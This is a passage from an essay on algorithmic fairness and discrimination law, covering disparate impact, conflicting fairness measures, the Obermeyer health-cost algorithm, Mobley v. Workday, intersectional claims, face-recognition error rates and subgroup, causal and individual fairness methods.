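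Later rulings and a 1991 amendment to Title VII developed *Griggs* into today's three-step claim. The claimant first proves a disparity. The employer must then justify the practice that caused it. Even if the employer does, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

Duke Power could not justify its requirements. It had never studied whether they predicted good work, and employees who met neither requirement were still doing well in the same departments.

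The search for an alternative matters more now that employers use classifiers. A personnel manager in 1971 had a handful of tests to choose from, but a developer can train hundreds of models on the same records, and many will be about equally accurate but wrong about different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a duty to search for a model with a smaller disparity before they use one. A company can hardly do this without knowing people's groups. However, the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because a model that narrows the gap on old records may not do so for next year's applicants.

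### The four-fifths guideline

Suppose an employer hires 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 150 of 300 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.6. Under the federal guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC now proposes to withdraw, agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the employer would have had to hire 80 people from the first group.

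The ratio alone does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. With 500 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 100,000 times. If the employer had hired 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 15 of 30 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in six. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises fixed thresholds because they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. It proposes instead a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group and identifies cases with too little data to tell.

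The result also depends on which outcome one counts. If a school admits 90% of one group and 99% of another, the admission rates are close, with a ratio of 0.91, but the school rejects members of the first group ten times as often.

The ratio also doesn't identify the cause of a disparity. The employer with the ratio of 0.6 might have been filling two kinds of job and, for each kind, hired applicants from both groups at the same rate.

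| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Hired for the more competitive job | 30 of 150 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Hired for the less competitive job | 30 of 50 (60%) | 135 of 225 (60%) |
| Hired in total | 60 of 200 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Here the whole gap comes from who applied for which job. That may clear the employer, unless its recruiters steered the first group towards the competitive job. Grazioso and colleagues warn that comparing only people who share some other feature can hide a disparity when that feature is a proxy for the protected attribute, and that deciding which features are legitimate is a moral judgment.

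Balanced overall results can also hide a disparity at one stage of selection. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let Black employees who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects each person's chance to compete. This weakens the complaint that disparate-impact law is a disguised quota system, since an employer can be held liable even when its overall results are balanced.

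A model may similarly favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the totals for women and men match. Ferrara describes a check in which a second model predicts each person's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. This check also requires a record of each person's group.

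### Why fairness measures conflict

Comparing selection rates does not account for whether the people selected were suited to the job. Other measures do, but they can't all be equal across groups at once, as in the COMPAS dispute.

In hiring, independence means that every group is selected at the same rate. Separation means that every group has the same rate of suitable applicants being wrongly rejected and the same rate of unsuitable applicants being wrongly selected. Calibration applies the idea of sufficiency to scores. If scores are calibrated, 80% of the people in each group who score 80% turn out to be suitable, and the same holds for every other score.

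In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people each apply for a job. In the first, 50 people would do the job well, and in the second, 32 would, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 32%. A test gives everyone a score of either 80% or 20%, and the employer hires everyone who scores 80%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 50 people, 40 of them suitable | 20 people, 16 of them suitable |
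| Score of 20% | 50 people, 10 of them suitable | 80 people, 16 of them suitable |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unsuitable applicants hired | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The test is perfectly calibrated, yet the employer rejects suitable people from the second group two and a half times as often.

The employer can improve one measure only by worsening another. To hire half of the second group, it would have to take 30 people who score 20%, about 24 of whom would be unsuitable, while rejecting people from the first group with the same score. To reject only 20% of the second group's suitable applicants, it would have to take about 48 low scorers. It would then hire 62% of that group's unsuitable applicants, compared with 20% of the first group's.

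Better programming will not remove the conflict. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that when base rates differ between groups, a classifier cannot have both equal error rates and calibration, or a closely related property, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

The right measure depends on the decision. Grazioso and colleagues point out that doctors have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women if an illness is more common in one sex. They should care more about missed cases and false alarms.

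The choice also depends on how much one trusts the base rates. Employers estimate these from supervisors' ratings or records of who stayed for a year, because they can't directly measure who would do the job well. If supervisors underrate members of the second group, more than 32 of them may be suitable, and the score is calibrated to the supervisors' opinions rather than to actual suitability.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

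A well-known example of a misleading outcome comes from American health care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that did not use race as an input. Hospitals used it to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments.

The researchers had records from one large teaching hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically referred anyone whose score was in the top 3%. The researchers could compare each patient's algorithm score with their actual health, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 such conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

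The cause was the training label, which was the cost of a patient's care. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both races, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. An auditor who checked only whether the scores predicted cost would have passed the algorithm.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained their own models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

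The developer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This evidence is unusually strong, because outside researchers rarely get a commercial system's inputs, scores and outcomes together. It may understate the problem, since people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file. The case is also easier than most, because everyone agreed that the programme was for sick people, so predicting cost was a mistake by the hospital's own standards. A lender that predicts default is already predicting what it cares about, so changing the label will not fix the problem as easily.

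Within days of publication, New York's health and insurance regulators told UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2022 California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chief executives what they were doing about racial bias in such tools. A federal rule of May 2024 banned discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients, and required health providers with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. That requirement does not seem to cover the algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied, because race was not among its inputs.

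### Testing, training and deciding

Obermeyer's team used race to test the algorithm and compare labels, but the new models did not need a patient's race to produce a score. Arguments about "using race" often fail to distinguish between uses that affect people quite differently.

When a lender uses sex only to test for discrimination, no applicant gets a different decision because of their own sex, at least until the lender acts on the results.

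The lender uses each past borrower's sex to train the algorithm, for example by adding a penalty for any gap in approval rates between men and women. The algorithm might then put less weight on months in the job. The finished classifier does not receive an applicant's sex, so a woman and a man with identical files get identical scores.

If the lender uses sex to decide, a man and a woman with otherwise identical files can get different decisions. The lender might refuse men whose estimated risk is above 12% but refuse women only if theirs is above 15%. A man at 13% would then be refused a loan that a woman at 13% would get.

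*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) identifies a serious weakness in using protected attributes only during training. In its invented hiring example, women had less work experience and, on average, longer hair. An algorithm that had to narrow the hiring gap without seeing applicants' sex when deciding began to reward long hair. This helped long-haired men and hurt some short-haired women, whom an ordinary model would have hired. The paper argues that using sex openly in decisions can narrow the same gap with less loss of accuracy and without these side effects.

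Since 1991, however, Title VII has forbidden employers in the United States to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The method that Lipton and colleagues found most efficient is therefore the one most likely to be illegal in hiring.

### Whether correction is itself discrimination

Opponents of correction say that changing a system because of its racial results itself treats people by race. They rely mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about New Haven firefighters. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate and the Hispanic rate was 34% of it, both far below the four-fifths threshold. The ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were all white.

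Five of the nine justices thought the city had thrown out the exam results because of the race of the people who did well. This made it disparate treatment, even though the city threw out everyone's results and so in one sense treated all candidates alike. A failed four-fifths test did not give the city the strong basis in evidence it needed, because the exams were related to the job and nobody had shown an equally good alternative that the city refused to use.

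The objection grew stronger in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that aims such as training future leaders were too vague for judges to measure. He added that when places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others, and that the programmes had no clear end. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, but Roberts warned universities against using essays to bring back the practices the Court had ruled unlawful.

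The two rulings make it very hard to defend a lower cut-off for one race. It is less clear how they apply to the use of race in training. A critic can argue that penalizing a model for the racial gap during training is the kind of indirect route Roberts meant, while a developer can reply that the same model evaluates every applicant.

Pauline Kim, a law professor, defends the developer in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that the objection assumes a correct model already existed and that the correction took something away from the people the model favoured. Before a developer has chosen the label, the data and the features, no such model exists, so nobody has a claim to its results. The firefighters in *Ricci*, by contrast, had studied for a particular exam and passed it. The majority in that case also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design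 it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

Kim's argument is strongest when the change corrects an error. Predicting illness instead of cost made the health algorithm better at finding sick patients, and the researchers used race only to detect the mistake. The argument is weaker when a developer knowingly picks a less accurate model to equalise selection rates. The employer with the calibrated test, for example, would have to hire people who score 20%, and could hardly explain why without mentioning their group.

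Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) by defending some uses of race as an input. A system could use race to interpret other facts, without giving anyone a bonus. If police arrest Black people more readily for minor drug offences, for instance, such an arrest is weaker evidence that a Black defendant will reoffend, and a model without race as an input will give it too much weight. This is a good argument about accuracy, but since the Harvard ruling, a public body that relied on it would take a large legal risk.

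Lower courts have been more willing to accept neutral rules that officials chose with race in mind. Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and set aside places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school. Asian American pupils' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%, while the Black and Hispanic shares rose. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2024, with two justices dissenting. The Justice Department now takes a stricter view for employers. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model trained to narrow a racial gap is more like the school's policy or New Haven's.

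### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring software is against Workday, whose recruitment tools score how well applicants match a job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, from which software could infer his race and approximate age.

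Workday argued that it sells software and is not anyone's employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected this defence at the pleading stage in July 2024. The federal statutes on race, age and disability define an employer to include its agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional employer task to it, such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its program to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly play a part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

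Lin was worried about a gap in liability. If a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, employers who used it without knowing this would not have intended to discriminate. Without the agency theory, it seems that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. She also rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But she let the disparate-impact claims continue. One person's rejections would normally prove little, but Mobley had been rejected over 100 times by many employers that used the same screening platform.

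Mobley alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. The age claim has gone furthest. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join that claim. Lin reasoned that the same evidence could show, for all of them, whether the system disadvantages older people. In March 2026 she held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute. HR Dive (2026) notes that Workday had cited two federal appeals courts that took the opposite view.

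On 22 June 2026, Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman and colleagues report that she also allowed a disability claim alleging that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave. She removed one plaintiff's new claim as an Asian American, and a theory based on Workday's recruitment of its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

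Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, in a ruling that Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists under 6 July. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), she thought an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end while the parties were still gathering evidence.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone, or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent. In September the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class. Their grounds are race, sex, age and disability, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block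 AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

Workday argues that for most of those 15,000 people there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If hiring rates by age were also similar between the two groups of employers, that would be a strong argument against causation, but declarations from unsuccessful applicants are a poor substitute for those rates.

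The plaintiffs have had trouble getting better evidence. Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. Workday also argues, according to Bot Mutiny, that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery contains no ages. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data because the company's lawyers had selected it in order to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler also ruled that Workday need not hand over its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to demand that data from them. The plaintiffs have subpoenaed other companies for the same information, and some have told them to ask Workday.

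## The view that protected groups are the wrong units

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday makes separate claims of race, age and disability discrimination. If a hiring tool rejected mainly older Black applicants and accepted older white and younger Black ones, the gaps by age and by race could each look modest. Some critics conclude that the law and auditors need finer groups. Others doubt that anyone can separate race or sex from the rest of a person's life, and still others think fairness is owed to individuals.

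### Black women at General Motors

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's rule of laying off its newest workers first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a recession.

The trial court rejected the sex claim because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though all of them were white. It also dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another race lawsuit against the company. It refused to consider race and sex together because that would give the plaintiffs a "super-remedy" and invite endless new groups formed by "permutation and combination". In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, the appeals court upheld the outcome in part but did not fully endorse the trial court's reasoning. By then the Supreme Court had decided that Title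 VII permits genuine seniority systems even if they prolong the effects of past discrimination.

The law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous and coined the term "intersectionality" for the problem. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argues that the court had taken white women's experience as the model of sex discrimination and Black men's as the model of race discrimination. Under that approach, Black women had protection only where their experience matched either model.

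In other cases, courts thought Black women were too different from white women or Black men to represent them in court. An appeals court doubted that a Black woman at Hughes Helicopters could represent the company's white women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. Another court did not let two Black women represent the Black men at their pharmaceutical plant.

Crenshaw's best answer to the fear of endless groups is in a footnote about white men. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination also combines two grounds, race and sex, since his employer may treat both white women and Black men well. She found no court that had rejected such a claim for combining them. A judge also has to consider only the combination that a claimant brings and must prove, not every possible one.

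*DeGraffenreid* was never the general rule in the US. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that Title VII protects Black women even if the employer does not discriminate against Black men or white women. Crenshaw acknowledges such rulings but objects that judges still treat these claims as exceptions.

### Age and sexual orientation in *Parris*

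Forty years after *DeGraffenreid*, the EU's court ruled similarly against David Parris, who had not married or entered a civil partnership by his pension scheme's age limit of 60. Howard (2024) explains the reasoning in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the age limit applied to heterosexual couples too. It found no unlawful discrimination by age, because the directive lets pension schemes set such limits. It therefore also rejected the claim of discrimination by age and sexual orientation combined.

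But a heterosexual colleague of the same age could have married in time, and a younger gay colleague still could. Xenidis (2021) points out in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination* that the rule harmed neither all same-sex couples nor everyone over 60. Advocate General Kokott had told the court that its judgment would reflect real life only if it analysed age and sexual orientation together. She also wanted a stricter test of justification for such cases.

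*Parris* is imperfect evidence that the law needs combined grounds, because Kokott also found unlawful discrimination on each ground separately. Howard gives the simpler example of an employer who rejects young women because they may have children but hires older women and young men. She thinks a claim based on age alone or sex alone would fail.

That depends on the comparison. If a court compares the young woman with a young man, only sex differs. The US Supreme Court did something like this in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), where a company hired fathers of small children but refused to hire mothers. Most of the people hired for the job were women, but the Court still said that the company could not have one policy for women and another for men. The Black women at General Motors could likewise have compared themselves with white women there and said that the difference was race.

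A well-chosen comparator therefore answers much of the criticism when an employer treats people differently on purpose. It helps less with indirect discrimination, the basis of most claims about classifiers, because courts there usually compare a rule's effects on whole groups, such as all women and all men.

EU law has changed slightly since *Parris*. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. The directive covers only pay, and its definition excludes Parris's combination of age and sexual orientation. *On uses, mis-uses and non-uses of intersectionality before the Court of Justice* argues that the existing directives already allow intersectional claims, and that the law could stay focused if lawyers organised it around gender, race and disability.

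### Face recognition since *Gender Shades*

The best-known evidence about software comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. They used 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type. The table gives the share of faces each program got wrong.

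| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ was equally accurate for darker and lighter men, and about five points less accurate for lighter women. If the effects of sex and skin type simply added up, its error rate for darker women would have been about 6%. Tests of sex alone and skin type alone would still have shown a disparity, since Xenidis quotes gaps of 8 to 21 points by sex and 12 to 19 points by skin type, but they would have given a poor idea of who was affected.

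Those error rates are out of date. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++, 17.0% for IBM and 31.4% for Amazon, which the first study had not covered.

Police use a different technique, which searches a database for the face in a photo. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the program that British police forces use on custody photos (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any match was false. With the match threshold at 0.8, false matches occurred in 3.8% of searches for women and 1.5% of searches for men. By ethnicity, the rates were 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. But the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the average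 for Black people was far from both.

People in the database may become suspects by mistake, and most of those at risk share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the photo. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches but cut correct identifications from 99% to 92%. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

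### The statistical cost of finer groups

The laboratory's figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish their rate from that of Black men only because the difference was so large.

Suppose an employer wants to check its selection rates for every combination of sex, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status. There are 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 60 cells. If a cell contains 30 people and the employer selects 30% of them, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30), or about 8.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 16 points either way, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 46%. To narrow the interval to five points either way, the employer would need about 323 people in every cell, or more than 19,000 in all.

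Real applicants are also not spread evenly across the cells. Suppose 1,800 people apply, of whom 10% are disabled, 4% belong to a particular ethnic group, 20% are in the oldest age band and half are women. If these traits are unrelated, the employer should expect fewer than one disabled woman from that ethnic group in the oldest age band. An auditor who tests all 60 cells at the usual 5% significance level should expect about three false alarms even if the employer treats everyone alike.

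Statisticians can make estimates for small subgroups more stable by adjusting them towards the pattern of larger groups. This works well if Black women's results roughly combine those of Black people and women, but badly if they differ sharply from both, which is the case Crenshaw's argument concerns.

Claimants can also lose because the numbers involved are small. At Hughes Helicopters, Black women held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. The court would not infer a discriminatory effect, partly because promoting two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level. The plaintiff could not use the larger disparities for women or for Black workers in general because she could not represent white women or Black men.

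Auditors can make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of equality. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a system that scans passers-by. At a threshold that some forces have used, only three volunteers set off false alerts, seven in all, and the published rates imply that one Black woman caused five of them. The laboratory classed the system as equitable at this setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the test could hardly have found a significant difference with so few alerts. The classification does have some support, because even the rate for Black women would stay just below the police guideline of one false alert per 1,000 people if the watchlist had 18,000 faces. At a lower threshold, their rate would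 exceed the guideline, and the laboratory classed the system as not equitable at that setting.

### Passing every single-ground test

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to hire 300 of 1,000 applicants.

| | Applicants | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White women | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| White men | 400 | 100 | 25% |

The employer hires 30% of women, 30% of men, 30% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants, so an auditor who checks sex and race separately finds no disparity. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to rig the result.

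Such exact balance is rather contrived, because the jobs that Black women lose have to go to Black men and white women in equal numbers. But real audits tolerate some difference, so an employer can pass them without any other group gaining jobs. If the employer hired 20% of Black women and 30% of everyone else, the ratio of hiring rates would be 0.93 by sex and 0.83 by race. Both ratios pass the four-fifths guideline, although Black women's hiring rate is two-thirds of white men's.

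### Subgroup fairness and multicalibration

Kearns and colleagues responded with subgroup fairness, which covers every group an auditor can describe using one or more protected attributes. The employer with 60 cells has 215 of these groups, from "women" to "disabled Asian women in the oldest age band". For each group, the auditor multiplies its share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and the result must stay below a limit. In the table, Black women are 10% of applicants and their rate is 20 points below the overall rate, so the result is 2 points and the classifier fails if the limit is 1 point.

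To train a classifier that passes, one algorithm produces a model and another searches for the group with the worst weighted gap. The first then adjusts the model to reduce that gap, and the two repeat this until the search finds no violation. No known method makes the search fast in every case, so in practice it may miss a group.

More troubling, the weighting protects the smallest minorities least. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants were Black women, the same 20-point gap would count as 0.4 points and the classifier could pass. Grazioso and colleagues explain that the weights are there because nobody can reliably estimate rates for very small groups, which is a good statistical reason.

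Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in each of a large collection of groups. Suppose 20% of all borrowers with a score of 20% default, but only 10% of the disabled women with that score do. The multicalibration algorithm lowers those women's scores to 10% and looks for the next mismatch. Each correction brings the scores closer to the outcomes overall, so the process has to end.

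Multicalibration is attractive to a lender because it usually improves accuracy. The groups need not match any legal ground. The invented lender could include people who apply after midnight on old phones, if somebody thought of that group or the search covered such combinations. But the correction may require the lender to know that an applicant is a disabled woman when it scores her, and some laws forbid using that information. Multicalibration also does not prevent a lender from refusing one group more often because its members default more, and it does not correct a misleading label such as the cost of health care.

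More recent methods handle more kinds of attribute. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, train a model to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between its predictions and all the protected attributes together. The penalty can include age in years rather than in bands. On the COMPAS data, a version that compared only white defendants with everyone else left gaps between men and women and among the other ethnic groups. The full version brought the average predictions for all combinations of sex and ethnicity close together but lost some accuracy. The developer controls how much accuracy is lost by choosing the penalty's weight.

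Grazioso and colleagues argue that comparing each group with "everyone else" also distorts audits. Suppose a lender approves 20%, 50% and 80% of applicants from three ethnic groups of equal size. The middle group shows no gap, and the lowest is 45 points below the rest, although it is 60 points below the top group. Grazioso and colleagues propose measures that compare all groups and all outcomes at once. These describe disparities better, but small subgroups still have too few people to measure reliably. Narrow measures are common. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 fairness measures and marks only three as allowing several protected attributes at once.

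### Whether anyone can change only a person's race

Some critics object to treating race and sex as separable traits at all, so using finer groups does not address their objection. They criticize the method of looking for discrimination by asking what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group.

Suppose the applicant who had been in the job for ten months, and whom the invented lender refused with a score of 17%, is a woman. Changing her sex on file makes no difference, because the classifier does not use it. A causal model also changes whatever depends on sex. If, in the model, childcare shortens women's time in the job by 20 months on average, her male counterpart has been in the job for 30 months, scores just under 12%, and gets the loan.

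A classifier is counterfactually fair if its prediction would be the same in both cases, so this one is unfair by that definition. Bian and You note that the definition treats every effect of a protected attribute as illegitimate. A broader version lets the modeller decide which causal paths are discriminatory. If the modeller decides that the lender may fairly count career breaks, whatever their cause, the same refusal becomes acceptable.

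In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject the assumption of "modularity" in causal models of sex, which means that one can change sex while the mechanisms linking everything else stay the same. This requires sex to be separate from its effects. In their view, many of the supposed effects, such as doing most of the childcare or being steered towards certain subjects, are part of what being a woman means in a particular society. Similarly, the ability to move diagonally is part of what makes a chess piece a queen, rather than an effect of being one.

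If a modeller strips everything social from sex, only a bodily feature is left, and it becomes hard to say why discrimination by sex is worse than discrimination by eye colour. If the modeller keeps the social part, changing a person's sex also changes other things about them. The same problem arises with race. A white counterpart of Mobley with the same degree from a historically Black college would be a very unusual applicant, and there is no fact about which other college would be equivalent.

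Defenders of causal methods reply that many studies change only what a decision-maker sees. Howard describes an experiment in Germany in which the economist Doris Weichselbaumer sent employers otherwise identical applications from women. Applications with a Turkish name got fewer interviews than those with a German name, and applications with a Turkish name and a photo in a headscarf got fewer still. The experiment measures how employers react to a name and a headscarf, which doesn't require anyone to imagine a Turkish woman who is otherwise exactly German. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow similarly treat race as a "bundle of sticks", including skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can vary and study separately.

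Judges also use such comparisons. In *Bostock*, the majority changed a gay employee's sex but kept his attraction to men. Justice Alito, dissenting, kept the attraction to one's own sex instead. He therefore compared the employee with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have dismissed, so sex seemed to make no difference. Calculation cannot settle which comparison is right, because somebody has to decide what counts as part of sex, much as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say.

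Their argument is therefore strong against software that reports one number as the true effect of race, but much weaker against experiments with applications. It also does not require the law to give up race and sex as grounds. Xenidis recommends reading the grounds structurally, as ways of capturing how a society produces disadvantage, rather than as fixed features of people. A judge who read them this way could treat a penalty for career breaks as part of sex discrimination without first imagining the woman as a man.

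### Fairness between individuals

A different group of critics would compare people directly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), on the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. They start with a distance d(x, x′) between any two people, which is small when the two are alike for the task. The difference in how the system treats them, D, must then satisfy

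D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ λ × d(x, x′)

where h(x) is the treatment that person x receives and λ is a constant. If λ is 1 and two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule. Applicants with scores of 11.9% and 12.1% are nearly identical, but one gets the loan and the other does not. To comply, the lender would have to decide by lottery near the threshold, which many applicants would find odd.

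The idea is appealing because it needs no list of grounds. The man at number 83A in The Hague could point to his neighbour at 83 as a comparison. The idea also fits the US Supreme Court's view in *Manhart* that Title VII protects individuals, and it would protect someone who is the only member of their subgroup.

But someone has to choose how to measure the distance between people. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's remark that "treat like cases alike" is empty until we know which similarities matter. Dwork and colleagues admit that the distance measure has to come from outside their theory. For example, the insurer can tell the man at 83A that flats and houses are not alike.

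Choosing how to measure similarity also brings groups back. If a lender treats a woman with ten months in her job as similar to a man with ten months, it may go on approving fewer women. If it treats her as similar to a man with 30 months because childcare explains the difference, it has used her sex to measure similarity. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which one community steers its most talented students towards engineering and another towards finance. An employer who wants talent has to know an applicant's community to understand what her degree indicates about her.

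Researchers have tried to learn the distance by asking people which pairs of applicants seem alike. This avoids writing a formula, but the people asked may share the prejudices of the selectors at St George's. Reuben Binns gives a better reply in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), arguing that the two ideals conflict less than they seem to because both depend on whether a difference between groups reflects an injustice that the decision should correct. If women's shorter time in the job reflects such an injustice, individual fairness gives as much reason to adjust for it as group fairness does.

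Software testers often avoid the question by treating two people as similar only if their files match in everything except the protected attributes. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) extend this from pairs to larger sets of such files. They tested a network trained on US census data, using 90 combinations of protected attributes, and found files for which changing only those attributes produced up to 19 clearly different outcomes. Comparing two files at a time would show that the network discriminates, but not how many different outcomes it gives. They then used the worst cases to retrain and constrain the network, which cut the number of discriminatory cases they could find from 2,245 to about 770.

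This is useful for networks that take protected attributes as inputs. But the hypothetical lender's classifier would pass with no violations because sex is not one of its inputs, even though it refused creditworthy women at twice the rate of creditworthy men.

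## How other variables stand in for a removed attribute

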